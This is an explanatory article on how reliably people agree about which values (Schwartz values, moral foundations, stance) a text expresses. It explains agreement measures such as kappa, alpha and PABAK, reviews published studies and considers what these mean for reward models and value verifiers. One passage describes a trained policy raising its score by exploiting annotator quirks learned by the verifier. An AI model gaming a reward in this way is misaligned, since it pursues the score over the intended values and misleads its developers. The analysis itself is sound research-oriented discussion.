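# How reliably humans agree on which values a text expresses, and what that means for reward models

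## What does it mean to agree on the values in a text, and how is agreement measured?

In value annotation, people called annotators read texts and record which values each text conveys. Social scientists use these labels to study public debate. AI developers use similar labels to train and check the programs that score a language model's answers, and the model then learns to write answers that score well. Annotators often disagree, even though they work from written instructions.

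Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) report in *Whose Values?* that all their annotators saw a strong expression of equality in the social media post "Not all disabilities are visible!" and that none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be modest about how much you can tell about a stranger's health at a glance, while others saw far less humility in it. Neither group clearly misread the post.

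Value expression is the extent to which a text conveys a given value, as judged by a reader. The definition includes the reader because two careful people can read the same passage differently without either making an error, when the passage supports both readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make this point about text annotation in general in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Agreement also does not guarantee that a label is right. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of the measures discussed below, that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

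### Four questions about the same text

Some apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The coding guide that Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues wrote for the annotators of *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* includes a useful test case, the message "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible."

The message clearly expresses moral condemnation, but the value behind it is unclear. The same words would most likely be a complaint about fairness if a secular liberal worried about civil rights wrote them, but might be a complaint about the violation of something sacred if a conservative Christian did.

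Whether a text supports or opposes a value, usually called polarity, is separate from whether the value is present. A post that mocks conformity, for example, is about conformity but opposes it. Epstein and colleagues describe earlier work by Borenstein and others, who trained one classifier for the presence of a value and another for its polarity, and found a strongly negative attitude to conformity on a forum for vegans. Measuring presence alone would not have distinguished that forum from one that praised conformity.

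People sometimes signal values they do not hold, as Hoover and colleagues acknowledge, and an annotator who sees only one short message cannot tell when this is happening. Hoover and colleagues therefore train annotators to stay close to explicit signals and to infer intent only where the inference is strongly defensible. But some inference is unavoidable. Their guide gives the example of someone who announces an intention to murder a dog because it is too cute, which a strictly literal reader would label as harm. Each annotator still has to judge how far to go beyond the literal words, and this is an obvious source of disagreement.

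Last, the reader may or may not approve of the value expressed. Someone who finds appeals to tradition tiresome can still recognise one. In principle, a reader's approval has no bearing on which values a text expresses, but whether annotators keep the two judgements separate is an empirical question.

### Three labelling schemes

Annotators need a shared list of things to look for before their labels can be compared. Research on values in text mostly uses three kinds of list.

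The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. According to Epstein and colleagues, his original 1992 theory identified 10 such values from a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries filled in. A refined version from 2012 has 19 values and is based on 6,059 respondents in 10 countries. The values are arranged in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite values conflict. The 19 values fall into four larger groups: self-transcendence (for example, caring and tolerance), conservation (tradition, security), self-enhancement (achievement, dominance) and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation).

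The circle matters for measuring agreement because two annotators who choose adjacent values for a post have nearly the same reading of it, yet a simple count of matching labels treats them like two annotators who chose opposite values. The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires that asked people about their own values, so it is a further assumption that readers distinguish the values in texts in the same way.

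Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Hoover and colleagues have annotators give each text one or more labels, with a separate label for each of the ten concerns and another for texts with no moral content. The researchers separate virtues from vices because "We must end suffering" and a call for kindness express different sentiments, though both belong to the care and harm foundation.

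A vice label shows that a text concerns a violation, but not whether the text condemns or supports it. In the theory, the label marks a prohibitive concern, so a text that denounces cheating is labelled "cheating" even though its author is defending fairness. But the sample entry in the coding guide, labelled "subversion", is a line from someone who wants to be anarchy and therefore supports subversion.

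In stance labelling, annotators are given a target, such as a policy, a person or a proposition, and decide whether the text is in favour of it, against it, or neither. The label doesn't record which values the text expresses, and it depends a good deal on the choice of target. A careful annotator has to mark the abortion message as unclear when the target is "legal abortion", but can readily mark it as "against" when the target is "the current state of abortion politics".

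### The measures

The simplest measure is raw or observed agreement (Aₒ), the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why raw agreement is hard to compare across studies. First, annotators who choose at random will match half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. Second, chance matches become more frequent when one label is much more common than the other. If two labels are split 95% to 5%, two people who guess in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items.

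Chance-corrected measures try to remove this. Let Aₑ be the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

These coefficients differ in how they calculate Aₑ. **Cohen's kappa** is for two annotators and uses each annotator's own label frequencies. If annotator 1 uses label k with frequency p₁(k) and annotator 2 uses it with frequency p₂(k), then Aₑ is the sum of p₁(k) × p₂(k) over all labels.

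**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to larger groups by counting pairs. Suppose c annotators label a text and nₖ of them choose label k. The agreement on that text is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

which is the proportion of annotator pairs that match. Three annotators who split two to one have one matching pair out of three, so the text scores 0.33. Averaging over texts gives Aₒ. For Aₑ, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels and summed the squared frequencies. (Strictly, this generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's; Artstein and Poesio lament the confusion that followed from the name.)

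**Krippendorff's alpha** works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels given to the same text, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. Alpha is attractive because the researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from 0 to 6, one can use the squared difference, so that a 5 against a 6 counts as 1 and a 0 against a 6 counts as 36. However, different distance functions give different alphas for the same annotations. Alpha also handles missing ratings, which helps when each annotator sees only some of the texts. For unordered labels, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

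**PABAK**, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, has the shortest formula. For two labels it is

PABAK = 2Aₒ − 1

Setting Aₑ = 0.5 in the formula for kappa, which assumes that chance alone would make both labels equally common, gives the same result. PABAK therefore only rescales raw agreement and adds no information to it.

### A worked example

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 texts and mark whether each one expresses humility. Each annotator finds humility in 100 texts, but they overlap on only 50.

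| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **A: absent** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two annotators both say "present" on 50 of the 1,000 texts and both say "absent" on 850, so raw agreement is 0.90. By chance they would both say "present" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of texts and both say "absent" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so Aₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, and PABAK is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.44 because the two annotators have identical label frequencies, and alpha differs from it only in the fourth decimal place. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a test case with exactly these proportions and reports the same figures.

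Now keep the 100 disagreements and change only how common humility is.

| Texts both mark present | Texts both mark absent | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 850 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 900 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The balanced case in the top row appears in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. The bottom row, which uses larger numbers for another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases, is the alarming one. Raw agreement is 0.90 even though each annotator found humility in 50 texts and they had none of those texts in common.

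Kappa changes with agreement on the rarer label. Of the texts that annotator A marked "present", B agreed on 90% in the top row, 50% in the middle row and none in the bottom row. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to this rate. They think the low figure is deserved, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and an annotator who says "absent" to nearly everything can reach high agreement without doing so. They concede that most of the labels in such a data set may still be correct.

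The effect also occurs in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary specialists who judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data to make "yes" and "no" about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

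Value labels are prone to the same problem because any one value is absent from most texts. Hoover and colleagues report a kappa of 0.03 and a PABAK of 0.94 for fairness in a set of tweets that other researchers had gathered to study hate speech. They regard the PABAK figures across their corpus as a sign of reasonably high agreement. That is generous for this set, because a majority of annotators found fairness in only 10 of the 4,961 tweets, so the 0.94 mostly reflects agreement that fairness was absent. Such agreement may be good enough for estimating how often fairness comes up in these tweets, but the kappa of 0.03 is worrying if the purpose is to find the tweets that express it.

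### Why figures from different studies do not line up

A study that reports 0.80 has not necessarily found more agreement than one that reports 0.44, because different measures can give both numbers for the same labels. Even two kappas are hard to compare if the value is common in one set of texts and rare in the other, and Kowalska and colleagues caution against such comparisons.

Some studies use none of these measures. Epstein and colleagues have people rate all 19 Schwartz values from 0 to 6, then compute a rank correlation between two people's ratings of a post, which shows whether they put the values in a similar order. Suppose one reader sees only a trace of caring in a post and another sees only a trace of tolerance. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, a raw agreement of 0.89, but their rank correlation is slightly below zero. If neither reader sees any values, they agree perfectly,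 but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out of the average. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading their correlations in absolute terms.

Agreement can be sensibly compared across studies only if they at least use the same measure and have a similar number of labels and similar label frequencies. Readers can recompute whichever measure they need if a paper gives the full table of counts, but many papers leave it out.

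*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) introduced the most popular verbal labels for kappa: "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records by how likely multiple sclerosis was, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Researchers who analyse the content of texts have usually been stricter, treating 0.8 as good reliability and 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this custom to a cautious remark by Klaus Krippendorff, who later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard. A kappa of 0.44 is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions under the stricter convention. Neither convention is based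 on a demonstration that agreement below its thresholds causes problems.

Kappa has a more concrete interpretation under some assumptions. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suppose that texts are either easy, in which case annotators always agree, or hard, in which case each annotator flips a coin. With two equally common labels, kappa then estimates the share of easy texts. In the balanced example, with 900 agreements in 1,000 texts and a kappa of 0.80, about 800 texts are easy and 200 are hard, and the annotators agree on half of the hard ones by luck. About 100 of the 900 agreed labels, or 11%, are therefore matching coin flips, and they remain in the data even if only the texts on which both annotators agree are kept.

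This model's assumption that people who disagree are flipping a coin is doubtful. People who disagree about humility may be guessing, but they may also have settled, different ideas of what humility is. An agreement coefficient cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the difference matters a lot for machine learning. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a learning program performed well on very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but badly on fairly reliable labels if the disagreements were systematic.

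### Reward models, value verifiers and reinforcement learning

A **reward model** is a program that takes a text, usually an answer to a prompt, and returns a numerical score. To build one, developers first have annotators or another AI system rate answers one at a time or pick the better of two. If several annotators judged the same answer, developers often combine their judgments into an aggregated label, by majority vote or by averaging. They then adjust the reward model until its scores fit the judgments. The model can then score any number of answers that no annotator has seen.

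A **value verifier** is a reward model or an AI judge that decides whether an output complies with stated values. An AI judge is a language model that is given the output and written criteria. Complying with a value takes more than expressing it, since an answer can talk at length about honesty and be entirely false. But the person or program checking compliance still has to interpret the text, so the disputes about humility or fairness described above come up again.

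**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by scoring its responses and adjusting it to score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy because it can be treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In a typical round, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, say eight, and the verifier scores each one. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. Developers repeat this over many prompts, and commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the original model. More rounds or a weaker penalty increase the optimization pressure, which is the push towards whatever earns a high score.

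Nobody consults the original annotators again during this process, so the policy can only respond to what the verifier has learned from their labels. An annotator labelling for humility who occasionally clicks the wrong box introduces random error, which the policy cannot imitate because it is unrelated to anything in the texts. If an annotator instead sees humility in every reminder that appearances can deceive, and few other people do, that is annotator idiosyncrasy, a stable tendency that the wider population does not share. Because this tendency is tied to a recognisable feature of the text, a verifier can learn it from the labels, and a policy can then raise its score by adding more such reminders.

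## How closely do people agree on which basic values a text expresses?

How much a verifier can learn from individual annotators depends first on how much those annotators differ. Published agreement figures for values in text range from below 0.1 to above 0.8, partly because researchers have given annotators very different tasks.

### A thousand readers of social media posts

Epstein and colleagues used by far the most annotators of any study of which of Schwartz's values a text expresses. To collect posts that people actually see, they recruited 281 Americans, roughly representative of the country in age, ethnicity, gender and party, to install a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds on X, formerly Twitter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, filtered out posts that were hard to follow or unsuitable for work. It also roughly scored the remaining posts for each of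 the 19 values, and the researchers used these scores to include more posts expressing the rarer values. They collected human ratings for 5,211 posts. A random sample from X would probably have contained more posts that express no values, on which agreement is easy.

A second group of 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, and the typical post had six raters. They first trained briefly on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and could not move on without choosing the right answers. They then took a test on four posts that, according to a pilot study, clearly did or did not express self-directed action or face (the wish to protect one's public image). Anyone with fewer than two right answers had to leave. This screened out people who hadn't understood the task, but those who passed could still differ widely in how they understood the other 17 values.

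Raters began with the broad groups of values and opened only the branches they thought the post expressed, ending with a score from 0 to 6 for each specific value. This saves time, but if two raters disagree about a broad group, they also disagree about the values within it, because one of them never reaches those values.

The mean rank correlation between two raters of the same post was 0.201. When Epstein and colleagues compared each rater with the rounded average of everyone else who rated the post, the correlation rose to 0.260, and it tended to be higher when more people contributed to the average. So people share some sense of which values a post expresses, and averaging makes it easier to detect, but one person's ordering of those values predicts another's poorly.

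Epstein and colleagues warn that rank correlation understates agreement, since small differences in scores can reorder the values, and they call their figures a lower bound. They also report that, on a scale from 0 to 6, a single rater's score for a value was on average 1.11 points away from the average of the other raters. Because so many scores are near zero, this seemingly small gap is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if scores were spread across the scale.

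Some raters explained their choices in writing. One post warned that an intense solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater praised it for informing people about a major event and saw care or concern for others in it. Another rater wrote about the beauty of the northern lights and saw humility and appreciation of nature. In a post about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one rater noticed the gratitude and another noticed the player's success. These raters all point to something in the post but differ over which part matters, and a longer definition of humility or achievement would not obviously settle that.

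### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Epstein and colleagues also compared people's ratings with those of three versions of a GPT-4o-based system, using posts they kept out of its training.

| A person's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as supplied | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
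| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on 600 posts on which raters had agreed unusually well, each labelled with the raters' average scores. It then agreed with individuals about as well as the average of eight or more other people did.

A model can match readers more closely than they match each other without reading posts better than a person does, if it predicts near the middle of their ratings. Suppose three readers rate a post 0, 3 and 6 for caring. Any two of them differ by 4 points on average, but a model that predicts 3 differs from them by only 2 points on average. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows the same pattern in 4,503 of these posts, using root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily. A language model's error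 against the consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for a human annotator.

For the last row of the table, each participant answered 25 extra questions about whether a post reflected a particular value. The researchers chose the questions that best captured how people differed in a pilot study, in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. One question was how much "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism, and another was how much the same post reflects novelty. A separate statistical model for each value then combined a person's answers with the fine-tuned model's scores to predict how that person would rate a new post.

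The rise from 0.294 to 0.334 suggests that people's readings are partly predictable from their readings of other posts. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value themselves also helped predict their ratings. But some of the rise may come from extra training data rather than information about the individual, because the final models were trained on ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 600. A fair test would compare the final models with the same models trained without the 25 answers.

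The 0.165 figure for off-the-shelf GPT-4o comes from one prompt and a model that is now two years old, so it is weak evidence about how current models would do. The finding that people disagree does not become outdated in the same way.

### Clearer texts and narrower questions

Agreement looks much better in studies that choose their texts more selectively or ask a narrower question. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had 12 annotators label 1,000 short Russian texts, with two annotators per text. For each text, they picked the most prominent of Schwartz's ten original values, keeping a guide with definitions and examples open throughout. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.582. The researchers balanced the set at 100 texts per value, so chance agreement is only about 10%, and rare labels don't lower kappa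 as they often do in other studies.

But these texts were easier than most. The researchers started with about 70,000 texts and kept only those for which two language models had independently chosen the same value, about a third of the texts that both models labelled. They then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. The human annotators still disagreed on 376 of these 1,000 texts.

The forced choice probably explains part of this. Two readers who both see security and conformity in a text but rank them differently count as disagreeing. The published percentages imply that in 339 of the 376 disagreements, one of the two annotators picked the same value as the models. Both annotators agreed on a value that the models had not chosen in only 13 of 1,000 texts. The annotators seem more likely to have been choosing between two plausible values than choosing at random, although the less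 common choice might also be a mistake.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) report the highest agreement, in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. Their AI judge, ValueJudge, identifies which Schwartz values are present in a piece of advice and whether the advice favours each one, goes against it or stays neutral. Two annotators independently did the same task on 240 texts that GPT-4o had written in response to requests for advice. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 across all four labels (favours, goes against, neutral or absent). For whether a value is present at all, the paper gives 0.75 in one place and 0.81 in another.

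Advice suits this task because it usually ends in a recommendation, and an annotator can ask what the recommendation is for. The AI judge's instructions are to count a value as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and to leave out doubtful cases. Rakshit and colleagues also revised the definitions as they compared the judge's labels with human ones. Under the revised definition, advice expresses benevolence only if it clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first, so general kindness no longer qualifies. Two people who have worked through such borderline cases will probably agree more than two who have not, but it is unclear how much of this work came before they labelled the 240 texts.

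Even with those definitions, the judge's labels matched human labels with a kappa of only 0.62. (The paper is again inconsistent about whether the comparison used 240 texts or 160.) In another check from the same project, two annotators had a kappa of 0.53 when deciding whether rewritten dilemmas suited the values they were meant to bring out. The 0.81 therefore describes how well one pair of people agreed on one well-defined task.

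*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora et al., 2024) had three annotators rank sets of three Reddit texts by how strongly each text related to a given value. The mean rank correlation between annotators was 0.63. With only three items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so average agreement fell between a perfect match and a single swap. The researchers made the task easier by including in each set one text that their classifier rated as clearly expressing the value, one in the middle and one that it rated as barely expressing it.

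Polarity was harder to label. Two annotators read 200 Reddit texts, 20 for each value, and marked whether each was positive or negative towards the value or had no clear stance on it. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) reproduces the guidelines, under which "I never went to church" expresses tradition while contradicting it. The annotators later agreed on a label for all 200 texts by discussing them, which gave the researchers a single set of answers to test their classifier against, but two other people might not have reached the same answers.

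### Which values divide readers most?

In the data from Epstein and colleagues, raters were furthest from the consensus on caring and humility (both 1.62 points), followed by dependability (1.51). They were closest to it on personal security (0.41), dominance (0.65) and resources, meaning power through wealth (0.69).

Most of the low errors are for values that people rarely saw in the posts. Even in the posts that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing personal security, the average human rating for it was only 0.63, and in the other posts it was 0.21. When nearly everyone answers zero, most ratings are close to the average, so the error is low. Preservation of nature also has a low error (0.74), but there is better evidence that readers recognise it, because posts picked out for it averaged 3.08 and the rest averaged 0.47.

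At the other extreme, humility was the only one of the 19 values for which human readers did not score the posts GPT-4o had picked out significantly higher than the rest (1.43 against 1.35). This may be partly because Schwartz's definition includes recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which a generous reader could find in a post about a solar storm.

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) published 5,270 arguments from four cultures, labelled with the values behind them. Borenstein and colleagues report that the annotators' agreement averaged an alpha of 0.49, well below the 0.67 that content analysts usually want even for tentative conclusions. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes a later expansion to 9,324 arguments,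 with sources ranging from religious texts to newspaper editorials. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 values. Researchers often call the collection the ValueEval data, after a competition that used it.

Most users of the data see only one combined label per argument, but Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) examined the individual annotators' answers in *Will Annotators Disagree?*. One argument favours a multi-party political system because it would bring fresh ideas. One annotator connected this argument with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security. Independent thought would be an equally defensible label.

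Homayounirad and colleagues measured agreement on the eight most frequently chosen values among the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most. Fleiss' kappa was "substantial" for dependability, "moderate" for caring, personal security and resources, and only "fair" (conventionally 0.21 to 0.40) for achievement, societal security and universal concern. In the social media posts, by contrast, dependability was among the most disputed values and achievement had a below-average error.

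Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that achievement is more subjective because it is tied to personal goals, whereas universalism rests on widely shared principles. Their own kappas give this little support, since agreement on both values is "fair". The Reddit rankings don't settle the question either, because Borenstein and colleagues found comparatively good agreement on universalism and security and less on self-direction. The results conflict partly because of the statistics used. Average error is small for a value that hardly anyone sees, while kappa corrects for that. The kind of text surely matters too. The present evidence is not enough to make a general list of easy and hard values.

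There is better evidence that certain values are hard to tell apart. Schwartz distinguishes concern for people close to oneself (benevolence, which includes caring) from concern for everyone (universalism). Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 language models on their Russian texts and found that the models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. In about half of all their errors, the models chose a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected if the wrong answers had been shuffled at random.

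Those errors came from models that saw only the names of the values, and people may make different ones. But there are hints that people also have trouble with this boundary. Two of the posts about caring that Epstein and colleagues selected because they separated raters concern health care for Korean American veterans and solidarity with Jewish people. Readers could see either post as caring for one's own group or as justice for everyone, depending on who they think the group is. Rakshit and colleagues also found it necessary to specify that benevolence applies only to close others.

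Homayounirad and colleagues also trained a language model to predict, from an argument alone, whether the four annotators would disagree about a value. It scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.51 for random guessing. The result suggests that disagreement is concentrated in arguments with recognisable features, but the researchers balanced the data with machine-made paraphrases, so the model might perform differently on ordinary arguments. They also accept that some of the variation they call subjective may be labelling noise.

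### High agreement that chance could produce

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an older project, has the same gap between raw agreement and kappa as the fairness labels that Hoover and colleagues collected. The project used GPT-4 to list values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations, such as honesty in the case of lying to protect a friend's feelings, and then trained smaller models to do the same. This task differs slightly from identifying the values a text expresses, because a text can describe a situation where a value is relevant without conveying that value.

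In one evaluation, three annotators judged whether each of 698 such items was relevant to its situation. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. Together, these figures imply that chance agreement was about 89.5%, so the annotators agreed less than one percentage point more often than expected by chance. With two possible answers, chance agreement is this high when annotators choose "relevant" about 94% of the time.

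A larger check of GPT-4's original lists has the same problem. All three annotators approved 91% of the items, but 97% of the individual judgments were favourable, and three people who each approved 97% of items at random would all approve about 91% of them (0.97³). The kappa was 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues attribute such low values to the skewed data, and they are right that the annotators overwhelmingly found the lists acceptable. But the annotators agreed little more than chance would predict on which few items were bad, and a verifier would need consistent labels for those items to learn to reject them.

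Two annotators who compared lists from different systems and judged which was more accurate agreed only 45.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05, so skew does not always explain a low kappa. Approval also depended on the wording of the question. It fell to an average of 81% when about 600 people in a separate survey said whether they themselves agreed with each item. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, people can accept that a consideration is reasonable for someone else without sharing it.

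### The figures side by side

| Study | Texts and labels | Annotators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 5,211 posts on X; 19 values rated 0 to 6 | 1,079, typically six per post | Mean rank correlation across values | 0.201 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 Russian texts; one of ten values | 12, two per text | Raw agreement | 62.4% |
| | | | Kappa | 0.582 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | 240 model-written texts; presence and stance for ten values | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 |
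| Borenstein and colleagues | Sets of three Reddit texts, ranked for one value | 3 | Mean rank correlation across texts | 0.63 |
| Borenstein and colleagues | 200 Reddit texts; stance towards a value | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.47 |
| Kiesel and colleagues | 5,270 arguments; values behind each | Crowdworkers | Average alpha | 0.49 |
| Homayounirad and colleagues | ValueEval arguments; eight frequent values | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | "Fair" to "substantial", depending on the value |
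| Sorensen and colleagues | 698 values, rights and duties; relevance to a situation | 3 per item | Raw agreement | 90.3% |
| | | | Fleiss' kappa | 0.073 |

Even the two rank correlations in the table are not comparable. Epstein and colleagues compare how people rank 19 values within one post, while Borenstein and colleagues compare how people rank three deliberately different texts on one value.

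Agreement varies too much across these studies for a single number to describe how well people agree on values in text. People do seem able to do the task, because the Russian annotators agreed far more often than chance would predict and the two ValueJudge annotators agreed even more. The ValueJudge annotators had explicit written advice, while the American raters had a short training and rated whatever appeared in people's feeds. Nobody has given the same texts to both kinds of annotator, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the texts, the definitions or the people.

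Which figure to use therefore depends on what a verifier is supposed to represent. If developers want it to apply one carefully written definition, the ValueJudge result is encouraging evidence that two people can do so consistently. The study of a thousand readers is a better guide if the verifier should reflect what the public sees in a text, because two people who looked at the same post often saw different values in it.

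## How closely do people agree on moral foundations?

In the best-known collection of texts labeled for moral foundations, agreement between annotators is mostly low after correction for chance. Higher agreement might be expected, since moral foundations theory has only ten labels, compared with 19 in Schwartz's refined list, and most researchers who use it train their annotators at length.

### Seven topics on Twitter

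In 2020, Hoover and colleagues published a corpus of 35,108 tweets on seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests after Freddie Gray's death, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and hate speech. Most tweets express no moral concern, so the researchers mainly picked those whose wording was closest to moral vocabulary. At least three trained undergraduates labelled each tweet.

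Early on, the annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. After that, Hoover and colleagues asked them to be consistent but to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement. They reason that there is no objective standard for a tweet's moral content, and that the closest substitute is consensus within some group. Low consensus may then mean that a tweet is only weakly linked to a foundation, and training people until they agree would hide this. Stricter training could probably have produced higher agreement.

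| Label | Lowest kappa (topic) | Highest kappa (topic) | Mean kappa, seven topics | Range of PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 (hate speech) | 0.44 (Sandy) | 0.31 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Harm | 0.18 (Baltimore) | 0.46 (Sandy) | 0.32 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Fairness | 0.03 (hate speech) | 0.53 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.31 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Cheating | 0.16 (hate speech) | 0.49 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.34 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
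| Loyalty | 0.11 (hate speech) | 0.64 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.29 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 (All Lives Matter) | 0.36 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.19 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Authority | −0.10 (hate speech) | 0.54 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Subversion | 0.05 (Baltimore) | 0.53 (Black Lives Matter) | 0.21 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| Purity | 0.10 (hate speech) | 0.28 (Black Lives Matter, #MeToo) | 0.21 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
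| Degradation | 0.07 (hate speech) | 0.28 (#MeToo) | 0.19 | 0.52 to 0.94 |

None of the 70 combinations of label and topic reaches even the 0.67 threshold for tentative conclusions.

The negative kappa for authority in the hate-speech tweets probably arose because one annotator used the label far more often than the others. A PABAK of 0.57 means that pairs of annotators agreed 78.5% of the time. Nearly all of these tweets had three annotators, and whenever three people split, two of the three pairs disagree. The annotators must therefore have split on about 32% of the tweets, or 1,600. A majority found authority in only 29 tweets, so in almost all of the 1,600, one person saw authority and the other two did not. If all three had used the label equally often and at random, more than 150 tweets would have had a majority by chance.

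Disagreement on this scale makes the rule for combining labels important. Hoover and colleagues count a label as the majority choice if at least half of the annotators gave it, so a two-two tie counts as "present". Most of the election tweets had four annotators. Of the 2,979 moral labels in that set from an even number of annotators, 61% were ties.

For *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on this corpus and two others. They counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it, so 22.3% of the tweets were labeled as concerning purity. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that only 9.3% of the individual annotations marked purity.

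### Who the annotators were

Hoover and colleagues describe 13 annotators, all students at the University of Southern California. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side, one in the middle and two on the conservative side. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave care (3.67) and fairness (3.55) much more weight in their own morality than authority (1.96), loyalty (1.86) or purity (1.46).

However, Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators in the data, as does *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). The most likely explanation is that several teams worked on the corpus over a few years. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) describes three trained annotators who had already coded 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, and Ren and colleagues found that some groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets. Hoover and colleagues collected the annotators'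 personal details after the labelling, so 13 may be the number who answered the questionnaires, which would leave the politics of the other ten unknown.

Separate teams would also make agreement harder to compare across topics. Agreement is highest for Black Lives Matter on six of the ten labels and tied for highest on a seventh. Those tweets may have been clearer, or the people who labelled them may have been more alike.

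### Rare labels and hard labels

In the table above, mean kappa is about 0.3 for care, harm, fairness, cheating and loyalty, and about 0.2 for the other five labels. Ren and colleagues pooled the topics and gave each foundation three possible values (virtue, vice or absent). Their alphas were noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

But those three foundations also appear less often, in 9% to 14% of the annotations, compared with 19% to 20% for fairness and care. Chance-corrected measures of agreement tend to be lower for rare labels. We can separate rarity from difficulty by comparing labels that were about equally common within one topic.

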